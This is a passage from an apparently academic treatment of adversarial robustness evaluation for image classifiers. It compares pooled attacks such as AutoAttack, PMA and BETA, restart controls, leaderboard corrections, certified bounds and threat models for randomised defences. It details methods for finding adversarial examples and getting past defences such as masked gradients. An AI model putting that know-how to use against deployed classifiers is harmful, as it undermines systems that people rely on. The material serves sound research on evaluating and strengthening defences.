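On seven of the eight models with the largest gains, cross-entropy alone left accuracy about 20 to 41 points higher than the strongest attack in the pool did, which is a typical sign of masked gradients. On such a defence, each attack fails on many pictures, and different attacks fail on different ones. A large gap between the losses' results therefore suggests that pooling will help more, but doesn't guarantee it. Cross-entropy also failed on the distance-based defence, but targeted DLR and FAB each succeeded on every picture, so pooling could add nothing.

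These gains compare the pool with the member that turned out strongest, which the evaluator knows only after running all four. That member would have been hard to pick beforehand, because targeted DLR was usually strongest on CIFAR-10 but Square Attack was strongest or tied for strongest on all nine MNIST models. On one of those MNIST models, accuracy was 93.56% under targeted DLR and 87.99% under the pool. On a CIFAR-10 defence with a discontinuous output, accuracy was 32.34% under targeted DLR and 18.50% under the pool.

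The largest gap between each attack and the best attack in the pool on the same model was just under 12 points for targeted DLR, 59 for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for cross-entropy. Pooling therefore mainly protects against a bad choice of attack. It helps little when the evaluator already knows that the defence is an ordinary adversarially trained network, and it requires extra queries, as the test by Melis and colleagues showed.

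### The control that many comparisons lack

Pooling $m$ losses means running $m$ searches, and extra searches tend to find more adversarial examples whatever loss they use. To show that using different losses helps, an experiment has to compare the pool with $m$ restarts of the best single loss, using the same search method and the same total computation.

Suppose one run with loss $j$ breaks picture $i$ with probability $q_{ij}$, and different runs are independent. The expected share of pictures that survive is then

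$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (1-q_{ia})^m}_{m\ \text{restarts of loss } a} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1-q_{ij})}_{\text{one run of each loss}} .$$

Restarts help on pictures that a loss breaks some of the time. If $q_{ia}$ is zero, restarts with that loss can't break the picture, so a different loss is needed.

For example, suppose we attack 100 correctly classified pictures using two losses, A and B. Both always break the same 40. On each of another ten, either loss has a 50% chance of succeeding per run. A also always breaks three pictures that B never does, and B always breaks two that A never does.

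| Runs | Expected number of survivors |
|---|---|
| A once | 52 |
| A twice | 49.5 |
| A once and B once | 47.5 |

The pool appears to gain 4.5 points over a single run of A. Running A a second time would also have gained 2.5 of those points, so only 2 come from the second loss.

Gowal and colleagues ran this control, giving regular PGD and MultiTargeted the same number of gradient steps. They tuned regular PGD's optimiser, step size and loss for each network but kept MultiTargeted's settings fixed. In their long CIFAR-10 runs, which meet the condition, the nine targeted losses beat restarts of one loss by 0.46 and 0.63 points. Further restarts of the single loss hardly lowered the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 networks, which fits the case where $q_{ia}$ is close to zero on the remaining pictures.

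On MNIST the result depended on the network:

| MNIST network | 180 restarts of one loss | 20 restarts of each of nine losses | 180 restarts of each of nine losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 88.49% | 88.89% | 88.45% |
| Similar size, trained by Gowal and colleagues | 91.98% | 92.96% | 92.05% |
| Smaller, trained by Gowal and colleagues | 74.13% | 73.56% | 73.11% |

With equal computation (the first two columns), restarts of one loss did better than nine targeted losses on the two larger networks, by 0.40 and 0.98 points, but worse on the smaller one, by 0.57 points. With nine times the computation, the targeted losses roughly matched the restarts on the larger networks. Targeted searches are guaranteed to succeed when a network is linear around each picture, and the smaller network is closer to linear than the larger ones.

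With this control, using nine losses instead of one changed accuracy by between +0.6 and −1.0 points. Xia and colleagues did not have this control, and the AutoAttack re-test didn't either, since its component attacks used very different amounts of computation.

### Two losses in one run

Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, came close to the same control with a much smaller budget. They gave every method 100 gradient steps per picture and tested it on 15 CIFAR-10 networks with adversarial training or similar defences. All searches started from the unaltered picture, so chance played no part. They compared four ways of spending the steps:

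- one run of 100 steps with a single loss, either cross-entropy or the margin loss;
- one run of 100 steps on a weighted average of the two losses;
- two separate runs of 50 steps, one with each loss, counting a success in either;
- one run that switches from cross-entropy to the margin loss after 50 steps and continues from the same picture.

Pooling the two separate runs beat the better single loss on all 15 networks, by 0.10 to 1.81 points and by 0.77 on average. It also beat both of the tested weighted averages on every network, as one would expect if the two gradients partly cancel. The single loss got one long run instead of the two runs from different random starts that a restart control would use, so some of the 0.77 points could come from making a second attempt.

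Switching losses in the middle of a run did even better, beating the pool on every network by 0.11 to 0.46 points. Antoniou and colleagues suggest that the second loss benefits from the progress made by the first, while a pool starts again with each loss. They also measured how far the picture moved at each step. With a single loss the moves eventually became small, but with two losses they increased sharply at the switch, so the search left the area where it had settled.

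Starting with cross-entropy and finishing with the margin loss worked better than the reverse order on all 15 networks. A likely reason is that cross-entropy depends on every wrong class and can guide the search to a promising region, where the margin loss, whose peak is in the right place, can then find an adversarial example.

The losses also have to differ enough for combining them to help. Across 25 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss always beat using either loss alone. The average gain over the better of the two was 1.05 points on CIFAR-10, 0.81 on CIFAR-100 and 2.08 on ImageNet. Switching from the margin loss to DLR changed the accuracy by between −0.06 and +0.04 points relative to the better of those two. The margin and DLR formulas are so similar that the second loss mostly continues the same search. Pooling both is likely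 to waste computation too, at least on networks with ordinary logits.

Antoniou and colleagues argue that switching may also explain the success of earlier attacks. The Margin Decomposition attack, for example, first maximises only one of the two terms in the margin loss and brings in the other later. Its designers credited the improvement to better balanced gradients. Simply switching between three standard losses reduced accuracy further than Margin Decomposition did on 13 of the 15 networks, with the same number of steps and step-size schedule.

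### Single attacks against AutoAttack

Robey and colleagues argued that one attack can replace the whole pool. Their Best Targeted Attack (BETA), which follows from their proposition about the margin loss, runs a targeted search for each wrong class and keeps the image with the largest margin. Each CIFAR-10 image has nine wrong classes, so running 30 steps per class takes 270 gradient steps.

AutoAttack was slightly stronger than BETA on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks at the time. It lowered their accuracy by a further 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points, or at most 17 more misclassified images out of 10,000, but took several times as many steps. Robey and colleagues describe this as matching AutoAttack without its heuristics.

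The result is strong evidence that a long list of attacks adds little on these networks. It is weaker evidence for BETA in particular, because targeted Auto-PGD with 30 steps came closer to AutoAttack than BETA did on eight networks and tied with BETA on the ninth. BETA is also a pool of nine losses if each target class is counted separately. The result therefore shows that nine targeted losses can nearly match AutoAttack, which supports pooling across targets more than relying on one loss.

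A later candidate uses a single formula for most of its run. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, apply the margin loss to probabilities instead of logits:

$$L_{\text{PM}} = \max_{j \neq y} p_j - p_y .$$

The search tool by Yao and colleagues already had this formula on its menu in 2021. Xie and colleagues explain why it works well. If $t$ is the leading wrong class, then

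$$\nabla L_{\text{PM}} = p_y\, \nabla(-\log p_y) + p_t\, \nabla \log p_t .$$

The first part is the gradient of cross-entropy and the second is the gradient of targeted cross-entropy, with weights that change during the search. While the true class is far ahead, the attack mainly lowers its probability. As the leading wrong class catches up, the attack puts more weight on raising that class's probability. The loss therefore shifts gradually from one objective towards another, while the attack by Antoniou and colleagues makes a similar change all at once.

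With 100 steps of ordinary PGD, the probability margin gave lower accuracy than cross-entropy, the margin loss or DLR on all 29 leaderboard networks tested. The advantage was larger on ImageNet, where it averaged 1.22 points over the best of the other three. The full Probability Margin Attack (PMA) also uses the two-stage scheme of the Margin Decomposition attack: it uses only one of the probability margin's two terms for the first 25 of its 100 steps, then switches to their difference.

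Of the 29 networks, two were less accurate under PMA than under AutoAttack, one was equally accurate, and 26 were more accurate, by at most 0.37 percentage points. In the paper's text, PMA surpasses AutoAttack on three CIFAR-10 networks, but on one of them both attacks left 71.10% accuracy. PMA took about 3% as long as AutoAttack. On one ImageNet network, PMA took 718 seconds and AutoAttack took 22,328.

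The following table compares these attacks with AutoAttack. A positive difference means AutoAttack was stronger. The row for switching losses uses the best version by Antoniou and colleagues, which had five restarts and a decreasing step size, and the AutoAttack figures that Croce and Hein published for the same five networks.

| Attack | Gradient steps per picture | Networks | Difference from AutoAttack (points) |
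|---|---|---|---|
| BETA | 270 | 9 | +0.03 to +0.17 |
| Targeted Auto-PGD, 30 steps per class | 270 | 9 | +0.01 to +0.15 |
| Switching between three losses | 500 | 5 | +0.11 to +0.43 |
| PMA | 100 | 29 | −0.03 to +0.37 |

AutoAttack takes 1,900 gradient-based steps and up to 5,000 further queries, so all four attacks need far less computation. Someone choosing between training methods during development could use any of the four and save AutoAttack for the final test.

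The agreement may not extend to other defences. Nearly all these networks come from the top of a public leaderboard and resist attacks through adversarial training, where gradients are informative. Like cross-entropy, PMA can fail on a defence with very large logits, because both parts of its gradient can round to zero. Adding targeted DLR to the pool would cover that case.

The gap between PMA and AutoAttack can also depend on the images. Xie and colleagues sampled 10,000 unlabelled images from the web and counted an attack as successful if it changed the classifier's prediction. On five ImageNet networks, PMA's success rate was 0.10 to 0.76 percentage points lower than AutoAttack's. On the usual ImageNet test images, the gap for the same networks was 0.08 to 0.34 points.

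### Seventeen attacks on ten networks

Xie and colleagues tested whether adding other attacks to a strong single attack still finds more adversarial examples. On ten CIFAR-10 networks, they started with PMA and added 16 other attacks one at a time. The added attacks combined several search methods with cross-entropy, DLR, the margin loss, the probability margin and a loss designed to reduce rounding errors.

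On nine of the networks, accuracy under all 17 attacks together was 0.10 to 0.28 points lower than under PMA alone and 0.07 to 0.18 points lower than under AutoAttack. The first four attacks added to PMA accounted for most of the drop. The last 12 broke at most five more pictures out of 10,000 on each of these networks. The comparison again did not control for computation, so repeated runs of PMA might also have broken some of the pictures that the added attacks broke.

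The exception was the tenth network, a mixed classifier designed to ease the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness. Its accuracy was 68.43% under PMA, 68.06% under AutoAttack and 67.07% under the 17 attacks. The last 12 attacks added made it misclassify 51 more pictures, about ten times as many as for any other network. In the AutoAttack re-test and the study by Yao and colleagues, the large gains were also on defences that differ from a plain network with informative gradients.

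Pooling two attacks gave most of the benefit. PMA and targeted Auto-PGD together reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack on all 29 networks, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, in about a quarter of the time. Xie and colleagues recommend this pair for future evaluations. Pools remain the standard in 2026, and Scionis and colleagues pool several attacks for each query budget.

Differences of this size can change a ranking, because leading defences often have similar scores. The mixed classifier ranked third in robustness among the ten networks under AutoAttack, 0.31 points ahead of the fourth, but fifth under the 17 attacks.

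## What does pooled robust accuracy guarantee?

For a deterministic classifier and a fixed set of test images, pooled robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, but it doesn't limit how much lower the true figure may be. Additional attacks have usually lowered the pooled figure by about 0.1 percentage points or less on ordinary adversarially trained networks, but by 2 to 11 points on a few other defences.

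### The proof

Let $C_i$ be the set of all candidates that the pool tried for image $x_i$, including the unaltered image. Every candidate lies in the ball $B(x_i)$, so

$$\max_{x' \in C_i} \ell_{01}(x', y_i) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in B(x_i)} \ell_{01}(x', y_i).$$

If the pool contains an adversarial example for a test image, then an adversarial example exists for that image. The fraction of test images with an adversarial example in the pool is therefore at most the fraction for which one exists. Subtracting both fractions from 1 reverses the inequality, so the pooled accuracy $P$ is at least the true robust accuracy $T$.

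Adding an attack enlarges each set $C_i$, and the maximum over a larger set can't be smaller. The new pooled accuracy $P'$ therefore satisfies

$$T \le P' \le P .$$

The bound holds whatever losses the attacks use, even if an attack is badly tuned or contains a bug, because the evaluator checks the perturbation size and predicted label of every candidate independently of the attack. The proof assumes that the classifier always gives the same answer for the same image, so it does not apply to defences that randomise their predictions.

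### Many attempts do not create false failures

Trying more attacks does not produce false failures in the way that running more significance tests produces false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, 20 independent tests on pure noise give at least one false alarm 64% of the time.

The evaluator counts an attack as successful only if the classifier mislabels a permitted image. If the ball around an image contains no adversarial example, no attack will succeed on that image, however many are run. Using 110 attacks, as Xia and colleagues did, did not make the test unfair, because true robust accuracy takes the worst case over every permitted alteration.

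Pooled robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so an evaluator can tune attacks on the test images themselves. This can only bring the bound closer to the truth, whereas tuning on test images in ordinary machine learning makes results look better than they are. The defence's designers don't have the same freedom. If they try 50 versions and keep the one with the highest pooled accuracy, they may have chosen the version whose adversarial examples the attacks are worst at finding, rather than the most robust one.

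### Agreement among losses

An image may still have an adversarial example even if every attack in the pool fails to find one, and using many losses adds little assurance if they all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of four attacks misses 10% of the breakable images. If the misses are independent, all four attacks miss only 1 in 10,000 breakable images. If a common fault causes the misses, all four miss the same 10%, and the pool finds nothing that a single attack would miss.

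The searches can easily share a fault, because most losses get their gradients through the same logits. Searches that all start from the unaltered image can end at the same local maximum. If a logit proxy leaves out part of the decision rule, every loss built on that proxy omits that part too.

### Leaderboard figures that fell

The RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 lists each entry's accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest accuracy in any known evaluation. In early April 2026, the second figure was lower for 16 of the 99 entries.

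The MeanSparse defence shows how a fault shared by the attacks in a pool can affect the pool's result. It inserts an operator into an adversarially trained network to remove small variations of the internal features around their mean. One such network had 72.08% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 71.07% without the operator. An attack fitted to the operator reduced the 72.08% to 68.94%.

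The fitted attack used both of AutoAttack's versions of Auto-PGD, but with BPDA, which replaces a troublesome step with a smoother one when computing the gradient. Attacks with either loss had failed on many of the same images because both losses depended on the gradient through the inserted operator. With BPDA, the attack found adversarial examples that changing the loss had missed.

The same reversal occurred on three other entries, one of them on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-100:

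| Defence | AutoAttack | Lowest known | Base network, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on a RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| MeanSparse on a WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on a WideResNet-70-16 (CIFAR-100) | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

Each defence looked more robust than its base network under AutoAttack but less robust after the further attack. The 75.28% in the table is the figure Bunzel's 2026 comparison gives for the leading CIFAR-10 model. With the corrected figure of 73.10%, that model ranked second in April, behind its own base network.

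Stable Neural ODE adds a component to a base network that computes its output by solving a differential equation. To break it, evaluators ran Auto-PGD on the base network and transferred the resulting images to the defence. This method needed no gradient from the added component, so it could succeed even though AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks had failed.

The largest correction was for k-Winners-Take-All, the network with a discontinuous output on which Square Attack had done much better than the gradient-based attacks. Its designers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, and AutoAttack measured 18.50%. Thirty restarts of Square Attack and one of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered that to 7.40%. In response, Croce and colleagues added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks. The leaderboard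 shows the warning for k-Winners-Take-All and Stable Neural ODE but not for MeanSparse, so a figure without the warning may still be inaccurate.

Most of the other corrections were small. Adding the MultiTargeted attack lowered 11 entries by 0.01 to 0.13 points, and an adaptive version of AutoAttack lowered one more by 0.37. These results suggest that AutoAttack's estimates are close to the true robust accuracy for ordinary adversarially trained networks, although MultiTargeted also relies on gradients through the logits.

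The corrections lowered three of the five highest AutoAttack figures on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard by more than two points, and only one of the other 94 by that much. This is probably partly because researchers examine leading entries more closely. But ranking by an upper bound also favours entries whose bound is far too high, so a surprising new leader is worth testing with an attack tailored to it before anyone relies on its score.

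### Certified accuracy bounds the truth from below

Certification approaches the problem from the other side. Instead of searching for an error, it tries to prove that the ball around an image contains none. One way is to compute, for each wrong class $j$, a number $b_j$ that the true class's lead can never fall below:

$$b_j \;\le\; \min_{x' \in B(x)} \big[z_y(x') - z_j(x')\big].$$

If every $b_j$ is positive, the true class wins everywhere in the ball and the image is certified. The certified accuracy $L$ is the share of test images with such a proof. Together with the pooled accuracy it brackets the truth:

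$$L \le T \le P .$$

Failing to certify an image doesn't prove that an adversarial example exists. Suppose two internal values $h_1$ and $h_2$ both equal the input, which can vary from −1 to 1, and the true class leads by $0.5 + h_1 - h_2$. The lead is always 0.5 because the two values cancel. A method that tracks only the range of each value has to allow for $h_1 = -1$ and $h_2 = 1$ together, so it gives a lower limit of −1.5 and cannot certify that the true class always leads. In a deep network, this looseness can build up from layer to layer.

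Croce and colleagues note that certified methods often greatly underestimate robustness, especially if certification was not part of training. Their leaderboard therefore reports only upper bounds on robustness, which are usually much closer to the true value.

RobustBench lists one CIFAR-10 model, trained to be easy to certify, with 32.24% provable accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack. These figures are lower and upper bounds on its true robust accuracy. Of the 10,000 test images, 3,224 have a proof of robustness, 6,736 have a known error, and 40 remain undecided, so no new loss could lower the pooled figure by more than 0.40 points.

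The narrow bracket came with low accuracy on unaltered images, of which the network classifies only 44.73% correctly. The leading network in April 2026 classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% correctly under attack, but the leaderboard lists no certified accuracy for it. Without one, its true robust accuracy is only proven to be between 0% and 73.71%.

### Estimating the gap with a larger pool

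When no useful certificate exists, researchers can compare an attack with a much larger collection of attacks. The attack's estimate of robust accuracy is too high by at least the fraction of test inputs for which the collection finds adversarial examples and the attack does not.

In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) built 576 attacks, only eight of them already known, by combining four losses with different optimisers, norms and other components. They compare these attacks with the Pareto Ensemble Attack, which uses the attack that gives the lowest overall accuracy at each perturbation budget. Despite its name, it doesn't pool results for each image. In the earlier example with ten images and three losses, it would give 50%, the accuracy under the strongest single attack, while pooling gives 30%. An attack can therefore match the Pareto Ensemble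 Attack and still miss many errors that other attacks in the collection found.

Attack rankings can transfer badly between ordinary and adversarially trained networks. In Sheatsley and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, the ten best attacks against an ordinary network under an $\ell_2$ limit had a median rank of 445th out of 576 against an adversarially trained one. A pool chosen for its performance on one kind of network may therefore be a poor choice for another.

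AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, does take the best result for each image. For 102 implementations of 20 attacks, it records the smallest successful change to every image. The smallest change found by any of them gives an empirical frontier, the lowest accuracy curve that the collection can produce. An attack's optimality index compares its own curve with the frontier:

$$\text{index} = \frac{a_0\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{a_0\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{frontier}}} .$$

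Here $a_0$ is the accuracy on unaltered images, $\varepsilon_0$ is the smallest limit at which the frontier reaches zero, and each $A$ is the area under an accuracy curve from 0 to $\varepsilon_0$.

Suppose a classifier gets four unaltered images right, and the smallest known changes that break them are 2, 4, 6 and 8 (in units of 1/255). One attack finds changes of 2, 5, 6 and 8. The area under each curve is the average size of the changes, which is 5 for the frontier and 5.25 for the attack. The index is (8 − 5.25)/(8 − 5), or 92%. At a limit of 4/255, however, the attack leaves 75% accuracy and the frontier 50%, so an attack with a high index can still greatly overestimate accuracy at the limit that matters to the evaluator.

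No attack had an average index of 100% under any norm, which supports pooling. For $\ell_\infty$ changes, targeted Auto-PGD had the highest average, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. The higher ImageNet score may partly reflect a weaker frontier, since Cinà and colleagues used 10 implementations there and 33 on CIFAR-10. The attacks they left out had done poorly on CIFAR-10, so including them might not have strengthened the frontier much.

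### A pool built to approach the frontier

Scionis and colleagues used the index to decide how to divide a fixed number of queries among attacks. Their procedure starts with an empty pool and repeatedly gives more queries to the attack that raises the average index most per added query. They built the pools on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, recording the result at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. The average index on the 13 new networks stayed within 0.4 points of the average on the original 17.

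For $\ell_\infty$ changes, 7,500 of the 12,000 queries went to a version of Auto-PGD with two losses, cross-entropy and DLR. The rest went to two attacks that search for the smallest change in other ways. The average $\ell_\infty$ index on the 13 new networks rose only from 99.29% to 99.57% between the smallest and largest budgets, so the smallest budget already gave most of the benefit.

The comparison with AutoAttack depends on whether the measure is the whole curve or one limit:

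| Norm | Index at least as high as AutoAttack's | Accuracy no higher at the standard limit | Average accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 13 of 13 networks | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| $\ell_2$ | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

At the usual $\ell_\infty$ limits, AutoAttack was therefore slightly stronger on average, even though it used at most 6,691 queries per image. This is not surprising, because the procedure optimised the new pool for the whole curve. The curve comparison is also less exact for AutoAttack, since Scionis and colleagues ran it at only ten limits and drew straight lines between the results.

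The frontier misses any adversarial example that all of its reference attacks miss. These attacks are all gradient-based and have full access to the network, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't faithfully evaluate defences with masked gradients or non-differentiable parts. On such a defence, a pool could score close to 100% because the reference attacks fail on the same images. A better check would add attacks that don't use the defence's gradients, such as random search or adversarial images transferred from another network.

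### When two pooled figures rank two defences

Comparing defences by pooled accuracy means comparing two upper bounds. Call the difference between a defence's pooled and true accuracy its slack, $s = P - T$. For defences A and B,

$$T_A - T_B = (P_A - P_B) - (s_A - s_B).$$

Slack is the amount by which pooled accuracy overestimates true robust accuracy. If classifier A has higher pooled accuracy than classifier B, A is truly more robust only if its slack exceeds B's by less than the gap between their pooled accuracies. Slack is never negative, so it is enough for A's slack to be smaller than the gap. A loose bound on B can't reverse the order, because it only means that B is less robust than its pooled accuracy suggests.

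The first MeanSparse network scored 1.01 points higher than its base network under AutoAttack, but AutoAttack overstated its robust accuracy by at least 3.14 points. Correcting this removed the evidence that the MeanSparse operator had helped. It didn't prove that the operator had done harm, because the base network's AutoAttack score of 71.07% is also only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

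A certificate can prove that one network is more robust than another. The certified network has a true robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, while another RobustBench entry, trained with Bilateral Adversarial Training, has at most 29.35%. The certified network is therefore more robust on this test set, although the other classifies more than twice as many unaltered images correctly. No such proof is available for the networks at the top of the leaderboard. A gap of a percentage point or more between ordinary adversarially trained networks is still good evidence that the higher-scoring one is more robust, because additional attacks have found few further adversarial examples for such networks.

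Scionis and colleagues also propose a ranking that doesn't depend on a single perturbation limit. For each image, they take the largest perturbation that any of the tested defences withstood, and they use these values to draw a reference accuracy curve. A defence's score, the Defense Optimality Index, is the area under its own accuracy curve as a percentage of the area under the reference curve.

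Ranking defences by accuracy at one limit can give a different winner from ranking them by an index of the whole curve. Among 20 CIFAR-10 defences, the leader on the index for $\ell_\infty$ changes scored 87.7% and the runner-up 83.8%. At the usual limit of 8/255, the runner-up was more accurate, at 67.9% compared with 66.7%. The index suits a user who cares about many sizes of change, but a higher index doesn't guarantee that a defence is better at 8/255.

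The index is still a ratio of two estimates, so a stronger pool can reorder the defences. Under an $\ell_0$ limit, which caps the number of changes, one network scored 60.3% and another 59.8% at 4,000 queries per image. At 12,000 queries, the first fell to 56.8% and the second rose to 63.4%. Extra attacks can't raise a network's measured robustness, but they also lowered the reference area, so the second network's score could rise.

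### Rejecting a candidate early

Adding attacks can never raise pooled robust accuracy, so Scionis and colleagues suggest starting with fewer queries when testing a new defence. A developer who has tested an established defence with 12,000 queries per image first tests the new one with 4,000. If the new defence's accuracy curve is already below the established one's, the developer rejects it without running the other 8,000 queries.

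The rule correctly predicts the result of the full test, since further queries can only lower the candidate's curve. Scionis and colleagues also conclude that the candidate is less robust. That conclusion requires the established defence's slack to be smaller than the gap between the curves, because otherwise a better attack on the established defence could reverse the order.

The assumption is reasonable in their example. At 8/255, the established defence had 66.7% accuracy and the candidate 36.0%, so reversing the order would take a slack of more than 30 points. If the established defence had instead been the MeanSparse network at 75.28% and the candidate its base network at 73.71%, with the same order at other limits, the rule would have rejected the base network. The fitted attack would later have lowered the established defence to 73.10%, below the base network's 73.71%.

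The developer should therefore run fitted attacks on the established defence before using it as a reference. The developer needs to do this only once, however many candidates follow. The rule is then safest when the gaps are large.

### Sampling error with 1,000 images

The guarantee applies to the images in the test set. Applying it to new images from the same source adds sampling error, which matters for Scionis and colleagues because they tested each network on only 1,000 images. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ random images, the standard error is

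$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

At 60% accuracy, the standard error is 1.5 points with 1,000 images and 0.5 points with 10,000, so the 95% intervals extend about 3 points and 1 point to each side. By chance, pooled accuracy on a sample can even be lower than the true robust accuracy over the population the images were drawn from.

An evaluator can allow for sampling error by raising the upper bound. If 67.9% of 1,000 test images withstand every attack, adding 1.645 standard errors gives about 70.3%. With roughly 95% confidence, the true robust accuracy over all such images is no higher than that. This bound remains valid if the evaluator tuned the attacks on the test images, because the pooled accuracy on those images is still at least as high as the true robust accuracy on them. However, the bound requires that the defence's designers did not use those images to train or choose the model.

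Comparisons on the same images can be more precise, because images on which both defences survive or both fail don't affect the difference. If $b$ images survive only under defence A and $c$ only under defence B, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} .$$

The two leading defences in the $\ell_\infty$ ranking differed by 12 images out of 1,000 at 8/255. If their results differed on 100 images, with 56 favouring one defence and 44 the other, the standard error of the gap is 1.0 percentage point, and chance could easily explain a gap of 1.2 points. If their results differed on only 20 images, split 16 to 4, the standard error is $\sqrt{20 - 12^2/1000}\,/\,1000 \approx 0.0045$, or 0.45 points, and chance is a much less likely explanation. Both cases give the same two accuracies, so the results for each image are needed to distinguish them.

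## Which attackers does the pooled number describe?

Pooled accuracy describes an attacker who can use a different loss for every input and test the resulting adversarial examples before sending one. Attackers with less freedom fool the classifier on fewer inputs with the same attacks. If the defence makes random choices, the right figure also depends on how many tries the attacker gets.

### An attacker who picks the best loss for each input

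The attacker acts after the defender has fixed the classifier, and can use a different loss for each picture. An attacker with a private copy of the classifier can run every search on every picture, check the predicted labels, and send only a candidate that works. If the classifier is deterministic, the real system gives the same answers as the copy, so this attacker succeeds on exactly the pictures that the pool marks as broken.

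Carlini and colleagues justify the private copy with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except a small secret, such as a key. They also ask evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary who spends as much time as the best attack needs.

Evaluators usually count any wrong label as a successful attack when they compute the pooled number, but some attackers need a particular error. In malware detection, for example, the attacker wants a malicious program to pass as harmless and gains nothing from the reverse mistake. The evaluator should then count only the errors that help the attacker.

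### Attackers who cannot use the whole pool

An attacker who must use one loss for all inputs can reduce accuracy only to the lowest value that any single loss produces. Goodfellow describes this attacker as someone who tries many algorithms and then deploys the one with the highest error rate. In the earlier ten-image example, the right figure for this attacker would be 50%, not the pooled 30%. The restriction is hard to justify in practice, because an attacker's program can run three losses instead of one.

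An attacker with no access to the classifier can't check which candidate works. Goodfellow suggests testing the candidates on a collection of other models and sending the one that fools the most of them. Suppose candidate A fools four of ten models, B fools nine and C fools two. The attacker sends B. If only A fools the real classifier, the picture counts as broken in the pooled result, but this attacker fails. For this attacker, the evaluator should therefore score only the candidate that fools the most other models. An attacker who can query the real classifier can try every candidate on it.

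Some services ban accounts that seem to be testing attacks. Goodfellow points out that an attacker with a private copy of the classifier avoids the ban by experimenting on the copy and sending only the chosen input. Without a copy, the attacker gets only as many tries as the service allows, so the evaluator should limit the candidates per picture to that number.

Goodfellow allows that an attacker with a perfect copy of the classifier may still lack the time to run many attacks if the image to be altered becomes known only at the last moment. A pool with a small query budget models this case. But Carlini and colleagues see few reasonable threat models in which an attacker can compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000, so a defender needs a specific reason to assume such a limit.

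### Should the evaluator assume the stronger attacker anyway?

Assuming an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier is appropriate for a general claim of robustness. An attacker without a copy of the classifier today may obtain one later, and a classifier that withstands every attacker with full knowledge also withstands those who know less. This argument applies to true robust accuracy but not to the pooled number, because a weak attacker using a method outside the pool can break pictures that the pooled attacks failed to break.

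The assumption can also lead a defender to reject a useful defence. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) found that several defences for language models performed much worse under a fully informed attack, but noted that they may still have practical value because real attackers usually know less. Carlini and colleagues add that where attacks are rare and errors do little harm, robustness may not justify any loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs.

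A sensible report gives the pooled figure first and adds a figure for the weaker attacker if the deployment imposes the restriction. The extra figure takes little work, since the evaluator can usually compute it from the saved candidates.

### Five candidates against a randomised defence

Some defences draw fresh random numbers for every prediction, for instance to add noise to the picture. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender to keep these numbers secret, provided the attacker knows their distribution. The attacker can then no longer tell from the private copy what the real system will do. The same picture may get the right label on one run and a wrong one on the next, so each candidate has a probability $q$ of fooling the defence.

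Suppose five losses produce five candidates for one picture, and each has $q = 0.2$ on every independent run. An evaluator who runs each candidate once and counts any success marks the picture as broken with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^5 = 67\%.$$

An attacker who chooses one candidate and sends it once succeeds only 20% of the time.

| What happens | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| Evaluator runs each of the five candidates once | 67% |
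| Attacker sends one candidate once | 20% |
| Attacker sends one candidate five times | 67% |
| Attacker sends one candidate ten times | 89% |

The 67% figure is correct for an attacker with five tries but far too high for an attacker with one, so the threat model must include the number of tries.

With a randomised defence, the distortion grows with every check of the label, because each check is a new random draw that can produce a false failure. Extra attempts can't create false failures on a deterministic classifier. An attack that checks after each of 100 steps makes 100 draws. If the defence mislabels an unaltered picture 2% of the time, 100 checks of that picture will show at least one error 87% of the time, without any attack.

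Let $q_{ij}$ be the probability that candidate $j$ for picture $i$ fools the defence. Against an attacker who knows these probabilities and gets $k$ independent tries, the accuracy is

$$A_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(1 - \max_j q_{ij}\Big)^{k}.$$

The attacker does best by sending the strongest candidate every time. For a deterministic defence, every $q_{ij}$ is 0 or 1, so the formula gives ordinary pooled accuracy for any $k$.

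One-try accuracy alone doesn't determine accuracy over repeated tries. If a defence is right 80% of the time on every picture, its accuracy is 80% for one try but 11% for ten, since it must be right on all ten. If it is instead always right on 80% of the pictures and always wrong on the rest, its accuracy stays at 80%.

### Choose on some draws and score on others

For randomised defences, Goodfellow suggests choosing the candidate that performs best on average over $m$ runs. The final score should come from new runs, because the choice depends partly on luck in the first ones. If all five candidates have a true error rate of 20% and the evaluator runs each one 20 times, the highest observed rate will average about 31%.

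A sound evaluation separates the two steps:

1. Generate the candidates, averaging the gradient over several random draws at each step. This averaging is called expectation over transformation, or EOT.
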